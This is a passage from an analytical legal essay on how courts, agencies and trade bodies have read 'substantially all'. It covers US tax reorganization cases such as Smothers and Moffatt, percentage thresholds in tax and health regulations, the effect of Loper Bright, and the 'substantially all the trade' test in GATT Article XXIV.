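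Companies planning a takeover wanted a more definite standard. The IRS's guideline for advance rulings, *Rev. Proc. 77-37* (1977), calls for the transfer of at least 90% of net assets and 70% of gross assets, both at market value immediately before the transfer.

A company with assets of $1,000,000 and debts of $400,000 has net assets of $600,000. The 90% minimum for net assets is therefore $540,000, and the 70% minimum for gross assets is $700,000. The company has to meet both, so it must transfer at least $700,000 of its assets and can keep no more than $300,000. That is too little to pay all its debts, so the buyer would normally have to take over at least $100,000 of them.

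The other limit is stricter when the same company has few debts. The figures below compare each limit with the value of the transferred assets, before subtracting any debts the buyer takes over.

| Debts | 90% of net assets | 70% of gross assets | Least that must move | Most that can stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $900,000 | $700,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | $810,000 | $700,000 | $810,000 | $190,000 |
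| $400,000 | $540,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| $900,000 | $90,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |

The limits are equal when debts are two-ninths of gross assets, or about $222,000 here. When debts are lower, a company can keep enough to pay them plus a tenth of what would remain. With debts of $100,000, for example, it can keep $100,000 for its creditors and another $90,000. The gross limit is stricter when debts exceed two-ninths of gross assets. It addresses the example in the last row, which worried the Board in *Smith*.

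The guideline fits the cases from the 1930s quite closely. Going by book values, the Smith Company would have met both limits, and the company in *Gross* would have missed the first. The gasoline distributor might have missed the first too, although the Third Circuit found its transfer of 86% sufficient. The Ninth Circuit later described that 86% as a share of net worth, which would put it below the guideline's 90%.

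That is possible because the guideline is only a safe harbour. The IRS stated that its operating rules "do not define, as a matter of law, the lower limits" of "substantially all". The Tax Adviser noted in 2008 that courts have instead applied a facts-and-circumstances test focused on operating assets.

### When the government argued that enough had moved

The focus on operating assets comes largely from cases in which taxpayers wanted to fail the test. In the decades after the Second World War, shareholders paid ordinary income rates on dividends but the lower capital gains rate on what they received in a liquidation, when a company closed and distributed its assets. That difference was the reason for the scheme Wellen described, in which owners move a business between two of their own companies and keep the spare cash.

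The IRS responded by treating the whole series of steps as a reorganization. Cash that shareholders take out of a reorganization counts as a dividend if it has the effect of one. But the Internal Revenue Code's *Exchanges of stock and securities in certain reorganizations* requires the second company in this type of reorganization to acquire "substantially all of the assets" of the first. The government therefore had to argue for a broad reading of the phrase, and the owners argued that too little had been transferred. In *James Armour*, a case of this kind, 51% of the assets was enough.

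Another case involved a consulting engineering firm in Long Beach, California. The firm had prospered for a decade and paid one dividend. In 1957 its owners formed a second firm, moved all the employees to it, and leased it the old firm's equipment. The new firm worked from the same offices and took on all the new contracts. The old firm finished collecting what its clients owed and closed. It never transferred its land or a set of building plans to the new firm, and these together made up 35.48% of the old firm's assets by book value.

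In *John G. Moffatt v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1966), the Ninth Circuit conceded that the owners had a point if only the percentage of book assets mattered, but it preferred the IRS's three factors. The firm had never used the land in its business, and its most essential asset was its skilled employees, who had all moved. The court therefore found that substantially all of the assets had moved. To show that percentages do not control, the majority mistakenly cited *Western Industries* as a case in which 85.2% had not been enough, when the D.C. Circuit had ruled for the company.

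Judge Craig dissented. He wrote that Congress would have said "operative assets" if it had meant that, and that the line, wherever it is, must be above 64.52%. He added that the share transferred would still be under 80% even if the firm's goodwill, which its books did not show, were valued at $180,000.

### How 15% became substantially all

J. E. and Doris Smothers owned two companies that rented out industrial uniforms in San Antonio, Texas. One had its own laundry. The other, Industrial Uniform Services, paid an outside firm to do its washing and had three employees, all route salesmen. When the couple closed Industrial Uniform Services in November 1969, it first sold its non-liquid assets to their other company for $22,637.56. Most of that was for an old apartment building. The rest was mainly for a former competitor's promise not to compete, two delivery vans, some baskets and shelves,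 a sewing machine and a part share in an aeroplane. The couple received everything else, chiefly $138,000 in notes owed to the company. They reported a capital gain on a distribution of about $149,000, and the IRS billed them for another $71,840.84.

In *J. E. Smothers and Doris Smothers v. United States of America* (1981), the Fifth Circuit held that a laundry company had acquired "substantially all" of another company's assets, although the assets sold came to about 15% of the seller's net worth. Judge Wisdom called the phrase "an inartistic way of expressing the concept of 'transfer of a continuing business'". He measured "substantially all" against all the assets necessary to operate the business, and only those, whether or not they appear on a balance sheet.

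Wisdom did not count the 15% toward the test, because both sides had agreed that the business needed none of the items sold. He counted the company's reputation, its sales staff and Mr. Smothers's services as manager. The laundry company hired all three salesmen, most of their customers followed them, and Mr. Smothers already ran both companies. Nearly everything the court counted had therefore moved to the laundry company.

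Wisdom gave a practical reason for not counting surplus assets. If "substantially all" meant more than 90% of everything a company owns, the owners could stop paying dividends until spare cash exceeded 10% of the total, then move the business to a new company and take the cash at the lower tax rate. A company that had built up only a little cash would not qualify for that rate, while one that had built up a lot would, so the test would reward owners for taking out more.

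He also explained why the base must include assets that accountants leave off the balance sheet. A lawyer who practises alone might list only a desk and chair as assets. If only those counted, he could put his practice into a company, let the fees build up there, and then move the practice to a new company with a new desk and chair, without transferring any of the old company's listed assets.

Judge Garza, in dissent, thought "substantially all" plainly means "all of the assets except for an insubstantial amount". He accused the majority of rewriting the phrase as "necessary operating assets". He also doubted that the business had moved even under the majority's reading, because the salesmen were free to work for anyone once the company closed, so the company had not transferred them. He noted that Congress had already enacted a separate tax on companies that accumulate earnings improperly.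 And he thought the ruling would discourage owners from finding jobs for loyal employees when they close a business.

Garza's point about the salesmen is fair, and the majority's answer relied partly on the burden of proof. In a note, Wisdom accepted that showing "most" customers had followed might not be enough if the government had that burden. But the couple had paid the tax and were suing for a refund, so the burden was theirs.

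### What a business needs can include cash

Measuring against operating assets does not always help the government. Iver Swanson owned a company that laid underground pipes. He closed it in 1960 and soon had a new company doing the same work. The government claimed that this was a reorganization too. A pipe contractor needs liquid assets to get bonding, a financial guarantee that it will finish a job, and the government did not dispute that this made the old company's liquid assets operating assets. Those assets had gone to Swanson himself, who pledged $500,000 of them to secure a bond for the new company's first big project and took them back when the project ended. In *Iver W. and Faith S. Swanson v. United States of America* (1973), the Ninth Circuit held that this brief use was not a transfer and that the new company had not acquired substantially all of the old company's assets. It also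 upheld a finding that there had never been a plan to reorganize, which was enough by itself to decide the case.

Stanley and June Rose owned a sawmill and a separate company that dried its lumber in three kilns. In 1968 the drying company gave its leases to the sawmill company for nothing and sold it the one kiln it owned for $72,740.46. The Roses took the remaining $318,818 in cash. In *Stanley B. Rose, and June Rose v. United States of America* (1981), the Ninth Circuit ignored the cash when deciding whether the drying company had transferred substantially all of its property, because the Roses had given no reason to think that drying lumber required it. The court also held that the government did not have to show that the Roses were trying to avoid tax.

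The base therefore depends on evidence about each business. For example, cash can be surplus in a kiln company but an operating asset in a pipe-laying company.

### Does the text or the purpose explain the results?

| Case | Share of assets that moved | Who said it was enough | Was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arctic Ice Machine* | 68% | Taxpayer | No |
| *Western Industries* | about 61% by book value, 79% by price | Taxpayer | Yes |
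| *Smith* | 71% | Taxpayers | Yes |
| *Pillar Rock* | 57% by cost, 68% by price | Taxpayer | No |
| *First National Bank* | 86% | Taxpayers | Yes |
| *James Armour* | 51% | Government | Yes |
| *Moffatt* | about 65% | Government | Yes |
| *Swanson* | not reported | Government | No |
| *Smothers* | 15% | Government | Yes |
| *Rose* | about 23%, if the leases were worth nothing | Government | Yes |

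Someone who read "substantially all" literally, and measured it against everything the company owned, would expect most of these transfers to fail. That reading fits *Arctic* and *Pillar Rock*, and probably *First National Bank*. The text alone doesn't explain *Armour*, *Moffatt*, *Smothers* or *Rose* well.

The government lost on this point in four of the ten cases, so the pattern is not simply that it wins. A better explanation is that judges usually ask whether the working business has moved as a whole. That fits eight of the cases, including *Swanson*, where something the business needed stayed behind, but not *Arctic* or *Pillar Rock*. Both of those companies sold everything except money that others owed them, and both failed the test. That money was arguably working capital, which Wisdom accepted as a necessary asset, but neither decision rested on that.

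In *Pillar Rock*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the base that it used in *Moffatt*. The court explained in a footnote to *Moffatt* that the taxpayer in *Pillar Rock* needed the phrase to avoid tax, so "a different standard of construction applies". Capital gains treatment is an exception to the way the law taxes most income, and courts read exceptions narrowly. Pillar Rock wanted an exception for reorganizations, and the engineers in *Moffatt* wanted the exception for liquidations. In both cases the court chose the base that kept the exception narrow.

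That account of purpose is coherent and shows how purpose can change the base as well as the threshold, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording. One provision refers to "properties" and the other to "assets", but Craig observed that the change was certainly not meant to narrow the phrase. The IRS's own guideline applies the same 90% and 70% to both. A deal like the Smotherses', in which 15% of net worth moved, would have been far from qualifying for a favourable ruling if the couple had asked for one, yet the government argued in court that it was a reorganization. The guideline did not prevent the government from arguing this, but taxpayers could reasonably find it hard to follow.

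Wisdom counted the company's reputation and staff as assets and left out its surplus. The first step is easier to defend, because a company's reputation is an asset in any ordinary sense and the Third Circuit had already counted goodwill in the gasoline case. But the first step could not have produced the result alone. If the $138,000 in notes had stayed in the base, the reputation and staff would have had to be worth about $1.1 million for the transfer to reach 90%, and the whole company had a book value of about $149,000. Leaving out property that the company plainly owned is hard to reconcile with "substantially all of the assets", and Garza was right that Congress could have written "operating assets".

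Wisdom relied on the law's history for that step. Before 1954 the provision had no "substantially all" condition, and courts almost always let the IRS treat these schemes as reorganizations. Congress added the condition in a set of changes aimed at a different abuse, the use of company splits to take out profits. The House also passed a provision aimed directly at these schemes, but the committee that settled the final bill dropped it, on the view that courts and regulations could deal with the problem. Wisdom took this as approval of what the courts were already doing. But the committee's report, which the Ninth Circuit quoted at greater length in *Rose*, also called the possibility of tax avoidance "not sufficiently serious to require a special statutory provision". One could equally read that as a decision to leave the matter alone.

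The history favors Wisdom over Garza, because it makes it unlikely that Congress added the condition to protect these schemes. But it does not show that Congress chose operating assets as the base. The judges chose that base because the ordinary one would have defeated the tax on dividends. The Claims Court (1983) soon adopted Wisdom's list of requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of terms* supports caution, however, because it provides that "reorganization" is "strictly limited" to the transactions the statute lists.

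A company that wants its takeover to be tax-free would take a risk by relying on *Smothers*. It could argue that transferring 15% of its net worth is enough because the business needs no other assets, but the government could cite *Pillar Rock* and the footnote in *Moffatt* that explains why "substantially all" is stricter for a taxpayer who relies on it.

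## Which laws attach a percentage to the phrase, and who may set it?

In the takeover cases, judges mostly declined to say what percentage "substantially all" requires. There are specific percentages in other areas of federal law. Those below range from two-thirds to 90%, and Congress wrote none of them. Three concern opportunity zones, low-income areas where investors get tax breaks for putting money into local businesses.

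| Law | Base | Measure | Threshold | Who chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-free division of a company, where a holding company relies on its subsidiaries' businesses | The holding company's gross assets | Market value | 90% | IRS, in a guideline |
| Foundations that do their own charitable work | Adjusted net income, or a minimum investment return if that is lower | Money spent directly on the work | 85% | Treasury, in a regulation |
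| Trucking exemption in pension law | Contributions to the pension fund | Money | 85% | A federal appeals court |
| Research credit | Research activities on one product or process | Cost, or another reasonable basis | 80% | Treasury, in a regulation |
| Opportunity zones: what a business owns or leases | Its tangible property | Value | 70% | Treasury, in a regulation |
| Opportunity zones: where the business uses its property | The use of each item | Time | 70% | Treasury, in a regulation |
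| Opportunity zones: how long the property qualifies | The period of ownership so far | Time, checked every six months | 90% | Treasury, in a regulation |
| Mental health parity | Medical and surgical benefits in one class of care | Payments the plan expects to make in the year | Two-thirds | Several agencies, in a joint regulation |

These thresholds are unclear without a stated base, as the IRS found with the first one. A company can distribute a subsidiary's stock to its shareholders tax-free only if both companies are in active business. A holding company that runs no business itself can meet this condition if "substantially all of its assets" are stock and securities of subsidiaries that do. In 1974 the IRS told companies seeking advance rulings that 90% by market value was enough, but didn't say whether to subtract debts first. *Rev. Proc. 75-24* (1975) specified that the 90% applies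 to gross assets.

Suppose a holding company has $80 million of stock in its subsidiaries, $20 million of unrelated investments and $20 million of debt. The stock is 80% of gross assets, so the company misses the guideline. The same stock would be 100% of the company's net assets, which are $80 million. The IRS didn't explain why it chose gross assets, but using net assets would have let a company hold any amount of unrelated investments bought with borrowed money. The 1977 guideline that sets the 90% and 70% limits for takeovers superseded this one.

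The foundation rule is more detailed about what counts towards the share. Many foundations give their money to other charities, but an "operating foundation" does its own work, such as running a museum, and is exempt from a tax on undistributed income. To qualify, it must spend "substantially all" of its income directly on that work. *Operating foundations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the phrase as 85% or more. A foundation with $1 million of adjusted net income must spend $850,000 on its own programmes and can give away the other $150,000. It does not have to show that the $850,000 came from income rather than donations.

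Applying the foundation rule's 85% threshold still requires judgment. Scholarships count as the foundation's own work only if the foundation keeps a "significant involvement" in the programme they support, and the regulation describes that test as a "qualitative, rather than a strictly quantitative, one". An official has to decide how important the foundation's role is before anyone can calculate the percentage.

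### Borrowing 85% from tax law

No regulation gave a number for the trucking exemption, so the arbitrator in *Continental Can* had to choose one. The arbitrator chose 85%, and a trial court enforced the award. Earlier decisions also favoured 85%, but they were weak authority because one had only mentioned the figure in passing and appeals courts had upheld two others on different grounds.

Easterbrook began by arguing that a company whose customer had paid 50.1% of a bill would hardly think it had received "substantially all" of the price. That rules out the bare majority that Continental Can argued for, but it doesn't show that the 61.6% trucking firms had actually contributed was too little. Judge Flaum's narrower opinion doesn't show that either.

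Easterbrook treated "substantially all" as a legal term that tax regulations had settled at 85% or more. His survey of those regulations was sound in 1990, but agencies have since adopted 80%, 70% and two-thirds for other laws, so a lawyer could no longer tell a court that federal regulations never go below 85%. Continental Can would still have lost, because 61.6% is below every figure in the table.

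The company also argued that almost no plans would qualify for the exemption under an 85% line. Easterbrook answered with a hypothetical in which Congress had written 85% into the statute and its committees had predicted that this would exempt two-thirds of the industry. If only 10% of the plans turned out to qualify, he reasoned, no court could lower the line to 60% to make the prediction come true, because "Congress enacted the percentage and not the expectation."

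But Congress had not enacted a percentage, and when a court has to choose one, evidence of how many funds Congress expected to exempt could reasonably affect the choice. Easterbrook's answer works only if "substantially all" already meant 85% to the members who voted for the statute, and Representative Thompson's statement to the House is the best evidence that it did.

Easterbrook also rejected the pension fund's argument that the court should read the trucking rule narrowly because it was an exception. He invented a word, "pepti", for a pension plan that does not get 85% of its contributions from truckers, and showed that Congress could have written the same law as a rule about peptis, with no exception in it. He concluded that a court should work out what the whole law means "without a thumb on the scales".

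### When nobody can prove the share

In the pension case, everyone knew that the share was 61.6% and argued about the threshold. The research credit has a known threshold, but it has led to disputes over what the share is.

The research tax credit gives companies back part of what they spend on research, but "substantially all" of the research activities must be part of a process of experimentation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* sets the threshold at 80%. In one of its examples, a carmaker wants to lower a car's hood to save fuel, and designing and testing alternatives makes up 85% of its activities on the car. The other 15% then also qualifies, provided it is research of an eligible kind. If the share were below 80%, the project as a whole would not qualify.

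Corn Island Shipyard built eleven vessels of kinds it had never built before, and its parent company claimed the tax credit for all of them. Both sides agreed to treat two vessels, a tanker barge and a dry dock, as representative of the rest. In the Seventh Circuit's *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), Judge Brennan held that the company had not met the 80% test for either vessel. He started from the rule that courts read tax credits narrowly, the kind of presumption Easterbrook had refused to use for the pension exemption.

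The company's simplest argument was that the vessels were new. One of its technicians estimated that 87% of the production workers' time on the tanker went into items that differed from those on an earlier tanker. That figure doesn't show that the company met the 80% threshold, because the regulation counts activities, not parts, and a welder can build a new part without experimenting. In an earlier case, a trial court in Texas had allowed the credit for a stealthy military landing craft largely because the vessel was so innovative, but Brennan rejected that reasoning.

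The correct fraction divides the cost of experimentation by the cost of all eligible research activities. The company argued that each vessel was a pilot model, meaning a version built to settle doubts about its own design, so the wages of the people who built it should count as experimentation. The U.S. Tax Court had counted those wages in the denominator but none of them in the numerator. The company had claimed $609,276 for managers, engineers and draftsmen across all eleven vessels. Even if all of that had been for experiments on the tanker, the fraction under the Tax Court's approach would have been only 19.6%, because the denominator also included the tanker's $2,505,491 in production wages.

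Brennan thought the Tax Court had miscalculated the fraction. If building a model could never count as experimentation, companies with more expensive models would be less likely to qualify, and a carmaker would be at an arbitrary disadvantage to a maker of plastic forks. He held that building a model can count when the company uses it to compare alternatives methodically. But the shipyard's main tests, which measured how much water the tanker displaced and whether the dry dock sank and rose properly, mostly checked that the vessels performed as the customers had ordered.

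The records for the other employees were no better. The company had not divided the $609,276 among the vessels. It claimed part of the lead engineer's pay based on an estimate of his research time, but he also ran payrolls, prepared bids and dealt with clients. The draftsmen mostly drew designs that engineers gave them. Brennan wrote that the statute requires the court to see evidence rather than take a claim on faith.

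The company might have done better by claiming only parts of its vessels. If a whole product fails the test, the regulation lets the taxpayer apply the test to a smaller part of it. Brennan accepted that the shipyard may have experimented on some parts, such as the notch in the tanker's stern where a tug attaches. But the company had claimed whole vessels and kept no separate records of the work on their parts, so the court could not calculate a fraction for the parts either.

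The company lost because it had the burden of proof and gave the court no sound way to calculate what share of the work was experimental. Brennan did not find that the share was below 80%. A court may estimate how much a company spent on qualifying research only after the company has proved that the research qualifies. The court cannot use an estimate to conclude that the work meets the 80% threshold. The problem came up again in the Seventh Circuit's *Moore v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024), where a couple claimed the credit for the pay of their company's president. The Tax Court found no proof in the record that he had spent any particular fraction of his time on qualifying research.

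The burden of proof therefore decides the case when nobody knows the share. If the IRS had been required to prove that less than 80% of the shipyard's work was experimental, the missing records would have hurt the IRS instead. The burden also helped the government in *Smothers*, where it was enough that "most" of the customers had moved. An exact threshold makes the burden heavier, because a party who can prove "most" may be unable to prove 80%.

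### One phrase, two numbers

The law on opportunity zones uses "substantially all" several times, and regulators did not set the same percentage for every use. Investors put money into a fund, which must keep 90% of its assets in zone property, as JD Supra's *IRS and Treasury Release Final Opportunity Zone Regulations* explains. Congress wrote that 90% into the statute, but for the businesses the fund invests in, it wrote "substantially all" instead of a percentage.

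The Treasury Department and IRS chose 70% for two of these uses of the phrase and 90% for another. At least 70% of a business's tangible property must qualify. To qualify, an item must be used in a zone at least 70% of the time and must have met that test for at least 90% of the time the business has owned it.

Because these requirements apply on top of one another, the combined share can be much lower than any one of them. Suppose a fund puts 90% of its money into a business that spends all of it on tangible property. If 70% of that property qualifies and each qualifying item is in the zone 70% of the time, about 44% of the fund's money is in use there. If the property meets these tests for only 90% of the holding period, the share falls to about 40%. With a 70% holding-period threshold, it could fall to about 31%. The officials cited this compounding as a reason for choosing 90%, since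 the lower threshold could leave too little property in use in the zones.

Some commenters on the draft wanted a 90% threshold throughout. The officials replied that the purposes behind each use of the phrase "are not uniform", and that a 90% test for use might discourage investment. They also rejected a special 90% rule for real estate businesses, partly because taxpayers and the IRS would have to track different rules for different industries.

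Some business property moves in and out of a zone, such as a plumber's van. The regulations let up to 20% of a business's property count even though staff use it both inside and outside the zone, if those staff regularly work from an office in the zone and managers there supervise them. The property also cannot operate exclusively outside the zone for more than 14 days in a row. Some commenters asked that the 90% requirement be checked only once, when ownership ends. The officials refused, partly because a business might own property for so long that the IRS's time limit for collecting the tax would run out before the check.

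### Two-thirds of medical benefits

The lowest number in the table, two-thirds, comes from a law meant to stop health plans from treating mental illness less generously than physical illness. Under that law, a financial requirement on mental health care, such as a fixed charge per visit, may not be more restrictive than the "predominant" one that applies to "substantially all" medical and surgical benefits. The agencies set "substantially all" at two-thirds in their 2010 rules, published in Tax Notes' *IRS, Other Agencies Publishes Regs on Equity for Mental Health Treatment*.

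Suppose a plan expects to spend $9 million this year on in-network outpatient medical care. It may charge patients for outpatient therapy only if they also pay a charge for medical care that accounts for at least $6 million of that spending. A charge of $0 counts as no charge, so making routine check-ups free reduces the amount that counts toward the $6 million. If the plan reaches that threshold, the most it can charge for therapy usually depends on the amount that applies to more than half of the medical benefits that carry a charge.

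The agencies divided care into six classes because a single test covering all medical care could have defeated the law. A plan might charge $100 for a hospital stay and $10 for an outpatient visit. If most of its spending went to hospital stays, a single test could have allowed it to charge $100 for an hour of outpatient therapy.

In 2023 the agencies proposed a two-thirds test for limits that are not numerical, such as a rule that patients must try a cheaper treatment first. A plan could apply such a limit to mental health care only if the limit also applied to at least two-thirds of medical benefits in the same class, according to *Final Mental Health Parity NQTL Regulations Executive Summary* (2024) by ERIC, an employers' group. The agencies dropped this test from the final version, under which compliance depends on how a plan designs and applies each limit and on the relevant data.

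### Why the numbers differ

Officials explained the opportunity zone percentages by their purpose, which accounts for the difference between 70% and 90%. The lower number leaves room for businesses whose work crosses a zone's boundary, while the higher one encourages them to stay inside it. But a purpose rarely determines an exact number. All the officials' arguments for 70% would have supported 65% or 75% about as well.

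It also explains the mental health rule poorly. A plan may charge for therapy only if it charges for "substantially all" medical care, so a higher threshold would protect more patients. A plan that charges for 70% of its medical care may charge for therapy under the agencies' two-thirds threshold, but could not if the threshold were 85%. If the agencies had chosen the number to serve patients, they would have had reason to set it well above two-thirds.

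Another possibility is that agencies set higher percentages where the share is easier to measure. A foundation can add up its spending from its accounts, and its threshold is 85%. Dividing an engineer's week into experiments and everything else is harder, and the threshold for research is 80%. Counting delivery vans that cross a boundary is harder still, and the threshold is 70%. Health plans don't fit this pattern, because they can estimate their spending from claims data but their threshold is only two-thirds. The 90% guideline on holding companies doesn't fit either, because the market value of a private subsidiary is often a matter of opinion.

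Copying from earlier law explains more of the numbers. Tax Notes includes the agencies' account of the two-thirds figure, which they took from regulations under a 1996 parity law. Thompson took 85% from tax law, and Easterbrook took it partly from Thompson. Once lawyers and officials know a number, copying it is easier than defending a new one. But copying doesn't explain why someone first chose a number, and the 2010 rules give no reason for two-thirds beyond the earlier regulations.

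A drafter who writes "substantially all" into a new law therefore cannot assume it will mean 85%. The number will depend partly on which older law the agency or court uses as a guide.

### Who may choose the number?

Congress can set the percentage itself, as it did with the 90% threshold for the assets of opportunity funds. A court cannot then lower the threshold to 80% because 90% seems harsh. The parties can still argue about what the percentage applies to and how to measure it, but only Congress can change the threshold.

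An agency can set a number by regulation, usually after publishing a draft and inviting public comment. The Treasury Department and IRS (2020) report that they received 180 comments on the draft that first proposed 70% for opportunity zones, and then held a public hearing. The IRS also considered comments and held a hearing in 2002 before finalising the research credit rules. A valid regulation binds the agency as well as everyone else, so the IRS could not deny the credit to the carmaker at 85% merely because it now preferred 90%.

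The 90% guideline for holding companies, like the one for takeovers, is only a safe harbour and does not have the same force. *Smothers* showed that such a guideline does little to restrain the government in court.

If neither Congress nor an agency has set a percentage, a court may have to. A federal appeals court's choice binds the trial courts below it, but other appeals courts can disagree. Courts are also poorly placed to pick a percentage for a whole industry. Easterbrook had the facts of one pension fund and a government study of nine trucking plans. An agency could have asked every fund how an 80% threshold would affect it, but he could not. That is a good reason for courts to follow Flaum's proposal and decide no more than the case requires, as long as they explain why the share in that case is too small.

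### Agency numbers after Loper Bright

For forty years after the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal courts often had to accept an agency's number even if they disagreed with it, because they deferred to any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives an example. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. A court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards.

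The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is ambiguous. They can still consider an agency's expertise and reasons, but only as far as they find them persuasive. In the motor case, a court would now ask whether "small" is best read to include 3 horsepower.

Reading the words "substantially all" cannot show that their best meaning is 80% rather than 82%. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that such ambiguity alone means Congress left the decision to an agency, and in *Continental Can* a court chose a percentage without any agency's help. A court could also decide what range the words allow and accept any number an agency sets within it. That seems the most workable approach, though it gives agencies back some of the freedom that the Supreme Court took away.

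The decision makes an exception when Congress gives an agency authority to define a term or fill in details. The court then asks whether the agency stayed within that authority and acted reasonably. The delegation is clearest when the statute names the phrase the agency may define, as in LawAI's example of a law that lets the Commerce Department define "frontier model". A general power to issue rules needed to carry out a statute is weaker evidence that Congress wanted the agency to choose the percentage.

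The lowest percentages are the most open to legal challenge. Few people would call 70% of something substantially all of it, and in other settings judges have read the phrase as "essentially everything" or suggested a floor of 90%. The opportunity zone rules are also vulnerable because they give the phrase different percentages within a single statute, where courts presume that a term keeps one meaning. The officials could answer that the phrase always means nearly all of what matters for the purpose, and that only the number changes. But a challenger would be hard to find, because investors benefit from the 70% threshold and taxpayers generally cannot sue over someone else's tax bill being too low.

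Patients are better placed to challenge the two-thirds rule. A patient whose plan charges for therapy and for 70% of medical care could argue that 70% is not "substantially all". The agencies' best reply is that Congress probably accepted the two-thirds meaning, because it reused the phrase in the 2008 parity law after regulations under the 1996 law had defined it that way. Easterbrook reasoned similarly when he read the phrase in the pension law to mean a percentage that officials had already attached to it elsewhere.

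A company arguing for a lower research credit threshold would have a harder case, because 80% is already below what most judges have thought "substantially all" means. A lower threshold would not have helped the shipyard either, because its records could not support any particular fraction.

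## Does leaving something out, or acting in stages, avoid the phrase?

Countries and companies can try to get around a phrase like "substantially all" even when everyone knows the percentage. Countries that must free substantially all of their trade might leave out a whole category, such as farming. A company barred from parting with substantially all of its assets might sell them in stages, so that no single sale is large enough to count. Delaware's 1967 amendment dealt with an easier case, in which a company keeps a little property that its business does not need.

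### Free trade without farming

Each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally has to charge all other members the same tariffs. Article XXIV of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, makes an exception for free-trade areas and customs unions. (The members of a customs union also charge common tariffs on goods from outside.) To use the exception, countries must remove tariffs and other restrictions on "substantially all the trade" between them. Without that condition, two countries could use the exception to give each other special treatment on only a few products.

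The leading decision is *Turkey – Textiles* (1999). Turkey formed a customs union with the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, and put quotas on 19 categories of Indian textiles and clothing. It argued that Article XXIV allowed the quotas, but the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, rejected the argument. A country that relies on the article has to show that its customs union meets the article's conditions and that it could not have formed the union without the disputed measure.

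The Appellate Body explained that "substantially all the trade" is less than all of it but "considerably more than merely some of the trade". That rules out very little, since a government could say it of an agreement covering 65% of trade or 95%. The Appellate Body was stricter about a nearby phrase, which requires members of a customs union to apply "substantially the same" duties and regulations to outsiders. A lower panel had thought that "comparable" regulations with similar effects would generally be enough, but the Appellate Body required something close to sameness. It agreed with the panel that "substantially" has both a quantitative and a qualitative side. The case was about a customs union, but the provision on free-trade areas also says "substantially all the trade", so the reading probably carries over.

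### Why governments never agreed on a number

In 1957 the members of the new European Economic Community proposed a threshold of 80% of total trade to defend their plan for free trade with their overseas territories. The WTO's *Analytical Index* of the GATT reports that many governments objected and wanted to judge each agreement on its merits instead. Some thought it unrealistic to hold Nicaragua and El Salvador to the same standard as a group of industrial countries with a large share of world trade.

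They also disagreed about which trade to count. The Europeans wanted to include trade among themselves, while other governments wanted to count only trade between Europe and the territories. Suppose the Europeans did $90 of trade with each other for every $10 with the territories. Under their method, they would reach 90%, well above the proposed threshold, by freeing all trade among themselves without removing any barriers between Europe and the territories.

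The most serious objection was that a trade barrier reduces the trade the percentage measures. Suppose two countries trade $95 million of manufactured goods and $5 million of food a year, and would trade $45 million of food if they had no tariffs on it. An agreement that leaves out food covers 95% of the trade that exists, but only about 68% of the trade that would exist without tariffs. A tariff high enough to stop all trade in food would raise the 95% to 100%. Countries could therefore do best on this measure by leaving out the goods they protect most heavily.

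Counting tariff lines, the categories of goods in a customs schedule, avoids this problem because a line counts even if nobody trades in it. The WTO's *Compendium of Issues Related to Regional Trade Agreements* (2002) includes a proposal to require 95% of all lines at a standard level of detail. But that measure gives a line for an obscure chemical the same weight as one for beef. There are roughly 5,000 lines at that level, so a country could leave out about 250, enough to protect its main dairy, sugar and meat products. The proposal therefore added a check on how trade was likely to develop as the agreement took effect.

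Other governments preferred a rule that no major sector may be left out, whatever its share of trade. Leaving out a sector had already caused a dispute in 1960, when the United Kingdom and six other countries formed the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Their founding convention exempted agricultural goods from its rules on removing trade barriers. Critics argued that "substantially all the trade" did not allow the members to exclude a major sector, even if the convention covered 90% of their trade.

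EFTA's members conceded that the percentage was not the only consideration. But they said separate farm agreements would remove barriers on a third of their agricultural trade, so they had not excluded the sector. They also pointed out that the wording of Article XXIV is "substantially all the trade", not "trade in substantially all products". They said its drafters had expected countries such as the United Kingdom to keep some barriers, particularly on farm goods. The governments examining the convention could not agree who was right.

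EFTA's textual argument is good, because the base in Article XXIV is trade, not a list of sectors. It is less convincing as a defence of counting only existing trade, since farm trade was small partly because of trade barriers. A rule about sectors corrects for that, but it is hard to find in the article's text.

Governments kept repeating both positions. One told a GATT working party that the phrase meant all trade "with minor exceptions", and certainly did not allow countries to exclude unprocessed farm goods. EFTA and Turkey told another GATT working party that they had met the requirement because their agreement and separate farm deals together covered over 90% of their trade. Even partial exclusions drew complaints. The free-trade agreement between Canada and the United States included much of agriculture, and reviewers recognised it as one of the more comprehensive they had examined.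 Several still doubted that it covered "substantially all" the trade, because it allowed restrictions on particular products, such as Canada's import quotas on eggs and dairy goods.

The preamble to the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXIV*, which members adopted in 1994, comes closest to a compromise. It recognises that a trade agreement contributes less to world trade "if any major sector of trade is excluded". That supports the critics of sector exclusions, but it does not say that such an agreement breaks the rule, and it could even be read as accepting that these agreements still contribute something. The members also did not define a major sector. *The “Substantially All the Trade” Requirement*, a list of questions for negotiators, asks what would count as one and how many years of trade to average. A qualitative rule therefore needs its own threshold. Likewise,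 if an AI system were weak in one area, someone would have to decide whether that area is major.

Governments also had little reason to settle the matter. A separate working party examined each trade agreement until 1996, when a WTO committee took over. Both have worked by consensus, so a country can block an unfavourable report on its own agreement. By 2002, only one of the reports that members had adopted stated clearly that an agreement complied fully with the rules, and the committee had not agreed on any reports. According to the WTO's compendium, governments were reluctant to supply information or accept conclusions that someone might later use against them in a dispute.

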